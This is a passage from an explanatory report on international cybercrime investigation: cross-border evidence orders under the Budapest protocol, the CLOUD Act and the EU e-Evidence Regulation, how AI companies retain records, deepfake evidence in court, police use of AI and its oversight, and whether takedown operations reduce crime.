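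A country can require a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority to supervise every order sent to its companies. It can also demand a copy of each order and tell the company not to comply, on the same grounds on which it could refuse mutual legal assistance. Hungary and Costa Rica have asked for supervision and copies in every case, according to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

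None of this is available yet, because the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect (Global Security Mag, 2022). The Council of Europe lists four parties: Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. The number had not changed by October. A fifth ratification would bring the protocol into force about three months later, but only between those five countries. The United States has signed but not ratified.

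### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, confirmed that American companies must give American authorities data they control even if they store it abroad. It also allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign governments send orders, including orders for content, straight to American companies. Britain's agreement has been in force since October 2022 and Australia's since January 2024.

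The British agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. An order has to target a specific person or account and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. Britain may not use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States. If A were Britain and E the United States, A could probably get the callers' prompts this way, provided the callers were outside the United States.

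The US Department of Justice told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had sent 20,142 requests in about two years, while the United States had sent 63. More than 99 per cent of the British requests were made under Britain's interception law. British law generally keeps intercepted content out of criminal trials, so most of the material was intelligence rather than evidence.

DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper that Microsoft helped to fund, draws on a private workshop of officials, academics and company staff. One participant called the British agreement heavily used and highly valuable, but not a "silver bullet". Limits that had looked minor, such as the ban on investigating the other country's nationals, caused more trouble in practice. In a separate dispute, Britain reportedly ordered Apple to give access to encrypted data. Lawfare describes fears that CLOUD Act agreements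 do too little to protect American privacy and security against such demands.

### The EU's ten-day orders

Regulation 2023/1543, the e-Evidence Regulation, took effect on 18 August 2026, according to the Irish government's website. It lets authorities in one EU country send a production order directly to a company's representative in another. A foreign company with many users in the EU must appoint a representative there.

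According to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026), a company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An emergency is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including one caused by an attack on critical infrastructure. Authorities can also order the company to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. A company that ignores an order without good reason can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

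The safeguards depend on what police want:

- A prosecutor can order subscriber data, or other data that police need only to identify someone.
- For traffic data and content, a judge or court has to issue or approve the order. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a short list that consists mainly of computer offences.
- In specified cases involving traffic data or content, the country where the representative is based also receives notice. It has ten days to object, for instance because the order would breach legal privilege, press freedom or fundamental rights. In an emergency the company hands over the data first, and the country has 96 hours to object to its use.

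The regulation covers only data that a company has already stored when the order arrives, as Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes. It doesn't cover live interception or financial services. Denmark, whose police led Operation Cumberland, does not take part because it has an opt-out.

The regulation may not cover every AI service. Besides communications services, it covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that keeps a searchable history of conversations probably meets this test, but a website that turns a voice sample into a clone and then discards both might not.

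### How the first months went

Many governments were late in passing the national laws that the system needs. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against 22 countries in March 2026 for not having passed them all, DFRLab reports, and research in June found that more than three-quarters still hadn't finished. These laws make companies appoint representatives to receive orders, and if a company has none, a prosecutor may not know where to send an order. EuroISPA (2026), an association of internet providers, complained of "a systemic readiness gap". Its members have an interest in a gentler start, but the law firm Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) also found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the first day.

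Ireland mattered most because many large foreign technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its justice minister expected that more than 600 providers could base their representative there, according to Matheson's *Ireland at centre of e-Evidence Package*. Ireland passed its law on 15 July, and the new system was operating by 10 August. But Irish authorities still needed a separate law before they could send such orders abroad (Morgan and Guard, 2026, *Ireland's new law to implement the EU e-Evidence Package comes into force*).

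EU authorities had begun issuing requests by 25 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Nobody appears to have published how many they have sent or how quickly companies answered, so it is unclear whether companies are meeting the ten-day legal deadline. Eurojust has set up a hub that helps prosecutors draft orders and resolve disputes with the country that has to enforce those orders.

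### Why an American company may still refuse

American law generally forbids companies from disclosing the content of communications directly to a foreign government. Suppose a French judge orders an American AI company to produce a suspect's prompts. Complying may break American law, but the company risks a European fine if it refuses. It can ask for a review, in which a court weighs each country's connection with the case and the interests at stake. DFRLab's participants expected considerable uncertainty because no court had yet applied this test to a real dispute.

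An agreement between the EU and the United States could lift the American ban. Lawfare explained that the two sides started negotiating in 2019 because their existing treaty could not handle the number of requests promptly. DFRLab reports that the talks were well advanced before the American administration changed in 2025 but are now frozen. A joint meeting of justice and interior ministers disappeared from the calendar in June 2026 without explanation. DFRLab attributes the freeze to a wider loss of trust, made worse by American demands to acquire Greenland, rather than to a legal problem the negotiators couldn't solve.

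The ban matters less for records that reveal no content. American law allows companies to give foreign police a customer's name, payment details and login addresses voluntarily, and many do. A European detective may therefore learn within days who paid for the account, then wait months to find out what that person asked the model to produce.

### Objections to direct orders

Under mutual legal assistance, an official and often a judge in the company's country examine a request before anyone hands over data. The EU's rules for subscriber data don't require anyone in that country to see the order. Salgado and colleagues note that the company usually receives only a standard certificate without the underlying order, so it may be unable to spot a bad one.

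Supporters reply that all EU countries must respect the same charter of fundamental rights. An order must be necessary and proportionate, and it must be one that could be issued in a similar domestic case. People can challenge it in the courts of the country that issued it. If an order seeks content, the second country can also object.

These safeguards seem adequate for the callers in the invented case. They are weaker for an anonymous critic of a government, because the name behind the account is what a hostile official wants, and a prosecutor can order its disclosure without notifying the other country. Requiring notice of every request for a name would slow thousands of routine fraud cases. A narrower rule could require notice only when there are signs that the user is a journalist, lawyer or political activist, though the company won't always know if that is the case.

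Defence lawyers complain that a prosecutor can obtain logs in ten days, while a defendant who thinks the same company's logs would clear him must persuade an authority to order them for him. The regulation permits this, and national law determines how easy it is. To protect the investigation, police may also delay telling a suspect about an order. That is often justified, but by the time he finds out, the company may have deleted records that would have helped him.

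Criminals can also exploit fast orders by forging them. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had sent forged emergency requests. The EU plans to prevent this with a secure network for orders and replies, but authorities may use other channels when the network isn't available. Companies should call the supposed sender back on a known number before answering an order that arrives through another channel, even when the deadline is eight hours.

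### What AI companies keep

An AI company's records can reveal much more than a phone bill. They may include a user's prompts, uploaded files, email address, payment details, login times and IP addresses, as well as the model's outputs. In the accountant's case, the most useful item would probably be the sample of the finance director's voice that the callers uploaded.

How long these records last depends on the company and the customer. Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI normally deleted a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user removed it. Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. It could keep prompts that broke its rules for up to two years, so a criminal's requests may be kept longer than an ordinary customer's. Some business customers have contracts under which the company stores no prompts.

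A court can override these policies. In May 2025 an American judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new chats until late September and affected huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the case.

Police were slow to use these records. OpenAI's transparency report for the second half of 2024 lists 71 government requests for user data, and the company disclosed data from 132 accounts. Google was receiving more than 200,000 requests every six months around that time. The number for AI companies has probably risen a lot since, but such totals don't show how many requests concerned AI-enabled crime or how often the data was already gone.

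In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. An undercover American agent was investigating the administrator of a child abuse site, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some harmless prompts to the agent. The agent could therefore give OpenAI the exact prompts. Investigators had identified a suspect by other means.

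If the suspect runs an open model on his own computer, no company sees his prompts, so police can't request them from one. The model's files don't record who used them either. To get any evidence, police in country B have to seize the computer, where they may find the model, a folder of outputs or a voice sample. Some popular image programs also write the prompt into each picture file, unless the user turns this off or deletes the prompt from the file. If the suspect instead rented a computer to run the model, the rental company may have his payment details.

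### The five-country case as a timeline

Suppose countries A and E are in the EU, the other three are not, and all five have joined the Budapest Convention. The times below are rough estimates that assume the authorities cooperate.

| What A needs | Route | Time to get it | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money in D | Bank recall and stop-payment alert | Minutes to hours | Within hours |
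| Files on the server in C | Preservation request, then mutual legal assistance | About a day to preserve, months to receive | Whenever the callers erase them |
| The AI customer's name and payment details in E | EU production order | Ten days | Usually after months or years |
| Prompts and the voice sample in E | EU production order with a judge's approval | Ten days, unless E objects | Perhaps 30 days after the callers delete them |
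| Bank records in D | Mutual legal assistance | Months | Usually after at least five years |
| Phones and computers in B | Mutual legal assistance, or B's own investigation | Months, or days if B acts itself | When the callers suspect police are coming |

The detective should first try to secure the money, then have the server's data preserved the same day. The request for bank records can wait, because anti-money-laundering rules generally require banks to keep them for at least five years.

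The harder problem is that she doesn't yet know country E is involved, because nothing in the phone call identifies the AI service. She may learn its name only from files on the server in C or a laptop in B. If C takes ten months to send its files, the callers may have deleted their prompts long before she can use a ten-day order in E.

If E were the United States, with no agreement in place, a second request could take another ten months, and the evidence would arrive nearly two years after the fraud. This delay is a strong reason to involve B early, because B's police can search the callers' office under their own law, and what they find may make several of the requests unnecessary.

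### Proving it in court

A court has to be satisfied that evidence from abroad is what the prosecutor says it is. The chain of custody, a record of who collected an item, who handled it and when, helps show this. For digital files, the record normally includes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so a court in A can check that the file it receives matches the one that police copied in C.

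A hash proves that a file hasn't been altered since the hash was calculated, but not that the file was genuine at the time. A prompt log doesn't prove who typed the prompts, especially when criminals use stolen accounts. Prosecutors need to connect the log to a person, perhaps through a payment, an IP address or a voice sample on the suspect's laptop that matches one in the log.

Data protection law may require police to remove details about bystanders, while the court wants an untouched record. *The CYBER-BRIDGE project* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an EU-funded system that stores a hash and a trusted timestamp separately from the content. Police can then share a redacted version while the hash still identifies the original, which authorised people can retrieve. The system is still at the pilot stage.

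Defendants also need to be able to question how police got the evidence. In 2020 French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and shared users' messages with other countries while keeping their method secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a national court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a decisive influence on the findings. The same problem could arise if a prosecutor relied on an AI company's secret system for linking accounts.

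### Is the recording a deepfake?

A court needs to decide whether a recording is fake when one side relies on it and the other disputes it. A fraud charge does not depend on that decision. In the accountant's case, the finance director can testify that he never made the call, and his phone records may support him.

Courts have already dealt with both claims that recordings might be deepfakes and deepfakes submitted as evidence. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but a California judge rejected that as a reason not to question him about them. In September 2025 another California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness.

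People can wrongly identify a voice they know. Listeners in a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. American courts normally allow a witness to identify a voice she has heard before, but these results suggest that juries should give that testimony less weight than they used to.

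Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested freely available deepfake detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored about half as well on video and audio as they had in older tests. Some commercial tools did better but were still less accurate than human forensic experts. Phone calls are especially hard to assess because compression removes some of the traces that detectors rely on.

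As with the banks' detectors, a good error rate can mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of fake recordings and 5 per cent of genuine ones, so that it is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine one. If the other evidence put the chance that a recording is fake at 1 per cent, a flag would raise it to only about 15 per cent. If the other evidence put it at 50 per cent, a flag would raise it to about 95 per cent. An expert who tells a jury that the tool is "90 per cent accurate" could seriously mislead them in the first case.

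In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards for expert testimony. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would apply to the output of a deepfake detector but would do little about a fake video presented as an ordinary recording.

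For that problem, the same committee drafted a separate rule and held it in reserve. The party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. This division seems sensible, because otherwise any defendant could demand an expensive forensic examination just by alleging a deepfake. But a defendant without money may be unable to produce that evidence, so courts would need to pay for an expert when a disputed recording could decide the verdict.

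## How do police use AI, and what limits them?

Police mostly use AI to decide what a person should look at first. After seizing a gang's servers or phones, they may hold more messages, pictures and payment records than they could review in years. Software can sort this material, translate it, compare it with older cases and suggest who is in a photograph. It is hard to find out how often the software is wrong, because most published figures come from suppliers or from tests in easier conditions than police face.

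### Sorting and translating seized data

The EncroChat hack gave police more than 60 million messages. An analyst reading one every ten seconds would need about a century of working time to finish. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol copied the data and planned seven machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples, to reduce how much its analysts had to read. Europol never used these models in an investigation, because its data protection supervisor intervened.

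The Netherlands Forensic Institute built a model that searched EncroChat messages for death threats so Dutch police could protect people in danger. This task suits imperfect software because an officer can read a flagged message in seconds and a false alarm does little harm. Missed threats are more serious and harder to count, since nobody read all the messages.

Translation software can help an investigator find the important part of a long conversation in a foreign language, but small errors can change a case. In 2018 a federal judge in Kansas excluded drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish sentence could mean "Can I find the car?" Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but software that scores well on ordinary text may still mistranslate slang and code words, so a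 human translator should check any passage that police want to use as evidence.

### Linking cases and tracing payments

Europol has used a system called EU Cares since October 2023. It downloads reports of child sexual abuse material from an American clearing house, compares them with Europol's own files and sends the results to national police. Europol had delivered 780,000 referrals this way by January 2025. Computer Weekly calls EU Cares an AI model, though much of what it does could be ordinary automation.

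Europol identified a risk that a wrong cross-match could make someone look like a distributor of abuse images. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that monitors how EU bodies handle personal data, found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automating this work. No error rate for the matching is public. The nearest figure comes from Germany, where the federal police found that 48.3 per cent of the 205,728 reports they received in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. Germany gets these reports directly from the clearing house, so the figure reflects the quality of the reports, not the accuracy of Europol's matching.

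Software traces cryptocurrency by grouping addresses that probably belong to the same owner. Some of this grouping uses fixed rules rather than AI. INTERPOL works with private firms on cryptocurrency analysis, according to Arab News, and many national forces buy similar services. In the American trial of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the laundering service Bitcoin Fog, a witness from the tracing company Chainalysis said she knew of no scientific study of its software's accuracy. The judge admitted the analysis anyway, and a jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. A wrong grouping can make an innocent person's wallet look like part of a criminal service, so investigators need to confirm each grouping with other evidence, such as an exchange's customer records.

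### Identifying faces and fakes

When police search a database for a face, the software ranks the stored pictures by similarity rather than naming the person. A trained examiner then compares the best candidates. INTERPOL and Europol both work this way.

In October 2024 Europol signed a contract for NeoFace Watch, facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, and uses it in a unit that investigates child sexual exploitation. NEC told Computer Weekly that an independent British laboratory had found no false identifications in live use under typical conditions. But the US standards agency NIST measured error rates of up to 38 per cent for an NEC algorithm on poorly lit photographs. Europol cited two NIST studies to support its choice, though one of them had not used pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, which are the kinds Europol would search.

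These figures are consistent because searching a large archive creates many more chances for two strangers to look alike than comparing passers-by with a short watchlist does. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in 100,000, a search of a million pictures would produce about ten false matches.

EDPS inspectors visited Europol in July 2025. EDPS's *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026) describes a facial recognition system, probably NeoFace Watch, that always returned 50 candidates, although the EDPS had recommended a cut-off. If each picture shows a different person, at least 49 candidates must be wrong, and all 50 are wrong if the person isn't in the database. The system didn't record the match scores or the order of the candidates, so a defence lawyer could not later find out how it had ranked a client. Europol was also still using an older system to produce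 leads from pictures that did not meet its current quality standards. The inspectors had no particular criticism of the examiners' checks.

Europol excluded children under 12 because the software may be less accurate with young faces. This reduces the risk of a false match but prevents the software from helping to identify the youngest victims.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that American investigators had tried software from the company Hive to separate AI-generated abuse images from photographs of real children, so that they could look for the real victims first. University of Chicago researchers had found Hive's detector about 98 per cent accurate, but they tested it on works of art. A mistake matters much more in an abuse investigation, because police might set aside a picture of a child who needs rescuing. It seems reasonable to let the software affect the order in which investigators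 review images, but not to let it close a case.

### The dispute over Europol's data

From 2017, the law allowed Europol to analyse data only about certain groups of people, such as suspects, their associates, victims and witnesses. But national police sent it very large files of unsorted seized data, which included people with no known link to a crime, and Europol kept the files.

In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort this material. Europol had a year to sort the data it already held, and had to delete any new data it could not sort within six months. In June the EU changed the law, and Europol now normally has 18 months to work out whom a dataset concerns, which it can extend to three years. It can also keep unsorted data for as long as it is supporting the investigation for which a country supplied the data. Transitional rules let Europol keep using much of the older data if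 the countries that sent it agreed.

The EDPS challenged the transitional rules in court, arguing that they undermined its independence by cancelling the effect of its order. On 17 November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the case (listed as C-698/23 P in CDE Universitat de València, 2026) because the EDPS had not shown, as required, that the rules directly affected its own legal position. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a critical account from a Swedish digital rights blog, points out that the judges did not decide whether the rules are lawful.

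Legislators can therefore undo a supervisor's order, and the supervisor may be unable to have a court review their decision. People whose data Europol holds might be able to bring a case, but most don't know that it has their data.

The EncroChat models caused a second dispute. Europol argued that machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks, so it did not have to consult the EDPS beforehand. The EDPS started the consultation anyway and treated the models as the kind of new system for which the law requires one (EDPS, 2022). According to Computer Weekly, ten inspectors visited in September 2021 and found that staff had written almost no documentation while developing the models and had not considered bias or statistical accuracy. Europol had no clear legal power to develop such tools for investigations until the 2022 reform.

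In *Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*, a speech he gave as head of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wiewiórowski (2025) said that using facial recognition to connect child abuse material from different sources could pass the legal test of necessity. He wanted each use to be assessed separately and police to keep AI-generated hints apart from facts they had verified.

According to the coalition writing for EDRi, the proposed new Europol law would let Europol begin sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if it considered the work urgent or if the EDPS had not replied within two months. Bellaert argues in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026) that the proposal expands Europol's powers without fixing existing weaknesses in its accountability. The EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants tighter limits on what data the agency keeps and why,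 according to Eunews's *Europol: expanded powers lead to greater risks to privacy* (2026).

An exception for urgent cases makes sense when a life is at risk. But the problems with the EncroChat models came to light because the EDPS insisted on reviewing them before Europol used them, and a broad exception would make such reviews less likely.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, except where it is strictly necessary to:

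- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass a law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

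Fraud and hacking are not on the list of crimes, so police normally could not scan a railway station for callers who cloned a finance director's voice, though they could scan it for someone trafficked into a scam centre. The Act also bans tools that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, as well as predictions, based only on profiling, that someone will commit a crime.

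Searching for a face in recorded video or seized photographs remains legal, but the Act classifies it as high-risk, along with some tools that profile people during an investigation or assess the reliability of evidence. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, test for accuracy and make sure the systems keep logs. Police must supervise how the systems are used. Two people must normally confirm a face match before police act on it, although a country can waive the second check for police. A program that only translates messages would probably not count as high-risk.

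These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amendment did not delay the bans. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

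The Act also exempts non-EU police and international organisations that use AI while cooperating with EU countries on law enforcement, as long as they provide adequate safeguards for people's rights. A German detective could therefore receive a match from an AI system that did not have to meet the standards the Act sets for her own force's systems.

Britain has looser rules on live facial recognition. Police in England have used it under their general powers and data protection and human rights law, without a dedicated statute. They have not needed a judge's approval for each deployment. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. The force counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. The false alert rate is low, but the force measured it itself, and ten cases are too few to show how large any racial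 difference is. The British government began consulting on a specific legal framework in December 2025.

### Guidance from INTERPOL and UNICRI

INTERPOL and the UN institute UNICRI published a toolkit for police forces on using AI in 2023 and revised it in 2024, with EU funding. It is based on the principles of lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. One questionnaire helps a force judge whether it has the staff, skills and rules to use AI. In another, officers rate how likely a particular system is to cause various problems and how serious each would be. The toolkit also includes a technical guide and a workbook with practical examples.

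The toolkit is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers to its questions. It is probably most useful to a small force with no data scientists, which could put the questions to a supplier before signing a contract. It is less useful to someone the software has wrongly identified, because it gives that person no right to see the answers or to complain.

### Training a model without sharing the files

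A model trained on many countries' cases might recognise patterns that no single police force can see. But data protection law, secrecy or the terms on which a country received evidence may prevent police from putting all the files in one place.

Federated learning is a partial solution. Suppose several forces want software that identifies malware. A coordinator sends each force a copy of the same model, and each force trains its copy on its own files. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, and the forces send back only these adjustments, called updates. The coordinator averages the updates and returns an improved model for the next round.

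Some files may still be too legally sensitive to influence a model that other countries receive, but if a force leaves them out, its own model cannot learn from them either. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a regional hub, run by an authority with legal responsibility for the area. Each force labels its updates as shareable or restricted. The hub uses both kinds for the region's own model, but a "policy gate" lets only the shareable ones continue to the national or international level. When the wider model comes back, the hub blends it with what the region learned from its restricted files.

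The researchers simulated four agencies in two regions, using public malware samples from eight families. They restricted two of the families, giving samples of them only to the two agencies in one region. Over five runs, the gate blocked all 50 restricted updates and passed all 100 others. The table shows how well each model recognised the restricted families, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed samples and false alarms.

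| How the agencies trained | Agencies that held restricted files | Agencies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.99 | 0 |
| Together, ignoring the restriction | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Together, leaving restricted files out | 0 | 0 |
| Together, with the gate | 0.96 | 0 |

With the gate, the models identified 93.0 per cent of the restricted samples, 4.4 percentage points less than if everyone had ignored the restriction. When the files were left out, the models identified none of them. Withanage and colleagues acknowledge that this was predictable, since a model cannot recognise a family that was not in its training data.

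On their full range of cases, three of the four agencies did about as well training alone as they did with the gate, and the fourth did slightly better alone. The experiment therefore shows that a hub can enforce a border, but not that cooperation is worthwhile. Cooperation would probably help more if each agency had only a few examples of a new threat, whereas here each had 300 training samples of every family it held.

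Several legal and practical problems remain:

- An update may still reveal something about the files behind it, and a model can memorise rare examples. Sending one abroad therefore needs its own legal basis.
- The gate relies on each agency's labels and cannot tell when one is wrong.
- Adding random noise to the updates protects the people in the files, but makes it harder to establish later which agency contributed what. A court might need to know.
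- The model's output is intelligence, not evidence.

The simulation ran on one computer, assumed that all the agencies were honest, and used no encryption. It also used statistics from all the agencies' data to prepare the samples, which a real system could not do.

### When a wrong match crosses a border

Europol argues that police need AI to close the "velocity gap". This is convincing for sorting large amounts of data, because without software most of it often goes unread. But AI would do little about delays caused by legal procedure.

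Police have the most reason for caution when they use software to identify a suspect. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after facial recognition wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a blurry security video. Detroit later agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on such a match alone.

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, over a bank fraud in North Dakota. According to American news reports, investigators there had identified her with the help of facial recognition. She spent more than five months in jail before the charges were dropped, after bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee at the time. The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches by early 2025. That is few compared with the number of searches, but there may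 be others because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software.

The Lipps case crossed only state lines, and a mistake that crosses national borders can be harder to correct. Suppose an analyst in country A sends country B a name from a list of candidates without the score or the original picture. B adds the name to its own database, where country C later finds it. C now has records from two police forces that seem to confirm each other, although both come from one search. If B issues a European Arrest Warrant and the man is in another EU country, the court there will normally not examine the evidence against him before handing him over.

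Police can reduce this risk by sending the original picture and the score with every match, stating that the match is only a lead, and requiring independent evidence before an arrest. They also need to record who received each match so that corrections can reach everyone with a copy. For EU Cares, Europol has agreed to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed" and to improve how it removes reports that the sender withdraws.

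## Do international police operations reduce crime?

Some international police operations reduce crime, but usually for weeks rather than years. The best evidence comes from operations against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. After police seized dozens of these sites in December 2022, attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, then recovered within about six weeks. The evidence on ransomware and dark web markets is weaker. The published figures for large anti-fraud operations such as First Light cannot show whether fraud fell.

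### What police count

Police can count arrests and seizures as soon as an operation ends. Convictions and refunds take much longer, and it is hard to attribute a fall in crime to one operation. Most announcements therefore describe activity, as the totals for First Light 2026 do:

| Published total | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 5,811 arrests | How many people courts convicted |
| 31,014 blocked bank accounts | How much money was in them, and how many belonged to innocent people |
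| 23,715 cases solved | What "solved" means |
| $293 million intercepted | How much victims got back |
| More than 142,000 victims identified | How many received any help |

INTERPOL published these totals ten weeks after the operation ended, when few suspects could have stood trial. It gave no figures for convictions, refunds or later fraud. It could ask the participating countries for them a year or two later, though some would probably not reply.

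The announcements about Operation Endgame have a similar gap, since they mostly list servers, domains and stolen logins. The US Justice Department reports convictions and sentences, but only case by case. The FBI gives a success rate for one part of its work. According to its annual report for 2023, its recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $758 million and got banks to hold $538 million, or 71 per cent. This rate takes failed attempts into account, but the held money has not necessarily been returned to victims, and the team works on cases that victims report quickly.

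### How much money did First Light stop?

Police solved about 15.5 per cent of the 152,808 cases that INTERPOL says they analysed during First Light. INTERPOL doesn't say when the cases began or what counts as solving one, so this is not an ordinary clear-up rate. Police solved about four cases for every arrest. One arrest at a scam centre might solve dozens of cases, and some countries may count a case as solved once they have named a suspect.

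The money can be compared with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate of $442 billion in scam losses for 2025:

1. First Light ran for 106 days, from 15 January to 30 April.
2. At $442 billion a year, victims would lose about $128 billion in 106 days.
3. The $293 million that police intercepted is about 0.23 per cent of that, or $1 in every $440.

This ratio is rough, because the alliance's survey covered earlier losses and fewer countries than First Light did. The survey also asked individuals about scams, while police intercepted "illicit assets", which can include money stolen from companies, gambling proceeds and money that criminals took before January. But even if true losses were a quarter as large, police would have intercepted less than 1 per cent of them.

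The ratio also doesn't measure the operation's effect on crime. Arresting a gang may protect people it would have defrauded, or another gang may defraud them instead. To measure the effect, researchers need to estimate how much crime there would have been without the operation.

### Attacks for sale

Researchers have been able to do this for denial-of-service attacks because they can record the attacks without relying on victims to report them. Sellers of these attacks, known as booters, charge from a few dollars a month, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured computers to increase its volume. Researchers run decoy computers that look suitable for this and record each attempt to use them in an attack.

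*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used five years of these records. It modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the long-term trend and the time of year, and looked for periods when the actual number fell well below the model's estimate. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), used a similar method to study two later rounds of seizures. It combined records from two decoy networks with a security company's data and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers.

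| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| FBI seizes 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

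The forum's closure, which followed a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, had the longest-lasting effect. Booters lost their central place to advertise and had to find customers through scattered chat channels.

Collier and colleagues found the falls in attacks first and then matched them to events, which makes a coincidence more likely. But the differences between countries support their explanation that the events caused the falls. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States, France and Germany but not significantly in Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

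*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon reopened under a new domain.

In the much larger December 2022 operation, the FBI seized the domains of the 48 biggest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. All the sites seized in May 2023 also came back, typically within two days. Many casual sellers had probably left by then, so the second round hit the most determined ones.

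The fall in attacks in December 2022 may be partly seasonal, since attacks also fell in two of the four datasets at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the takedown's effect as an upper limit. Some of them had helped police choose which booters to seize, so they had a reason to hope for a large effect, but they reported a small one.

If booter attacks fall by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks, that prevents roughly 2 to 5 per cent of a year's attacks, or about as many as booters would normally carry out in one to two and a half weeks.

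### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so researchers can count those victims. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, covers 12,250 victims named by 134 groups between February 2020 and March 2024. It compares these with 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions, server seizures and the release of free decryption tools.

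In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before anyone acted. In the other 17, seven groups stopped, eight continued and two changed their names. The study doesn't show how many similar groups would have stopped anyway. Ransomware brands are often short-lived, and the study cites an estimate that they lasted 70 days on average in 2022.

According to the study's summary, groups that continued typically had fewer victims afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individual cases can mislead. The group Cl0p named 66 victims before police arrested six people in 2021, and it named 464 after the arrests. LockBit, one of the largest ransomware services, named 1,574 victims before a major operation in February 2024 and 19 after it, but the data ended about two weeks after the operation.

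Operation Cronos, which targeted LockBit, is the best documented. Police from several countries seized 34 servers and about 1,000 decryption keys. LockBit was back online within about a week. In May 2024, police named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader. Despite LockBit's quick return, its revenue fell by almost 80 per cent, according to a Chainalysis estimate cited in *Inside LockBit* (2025).

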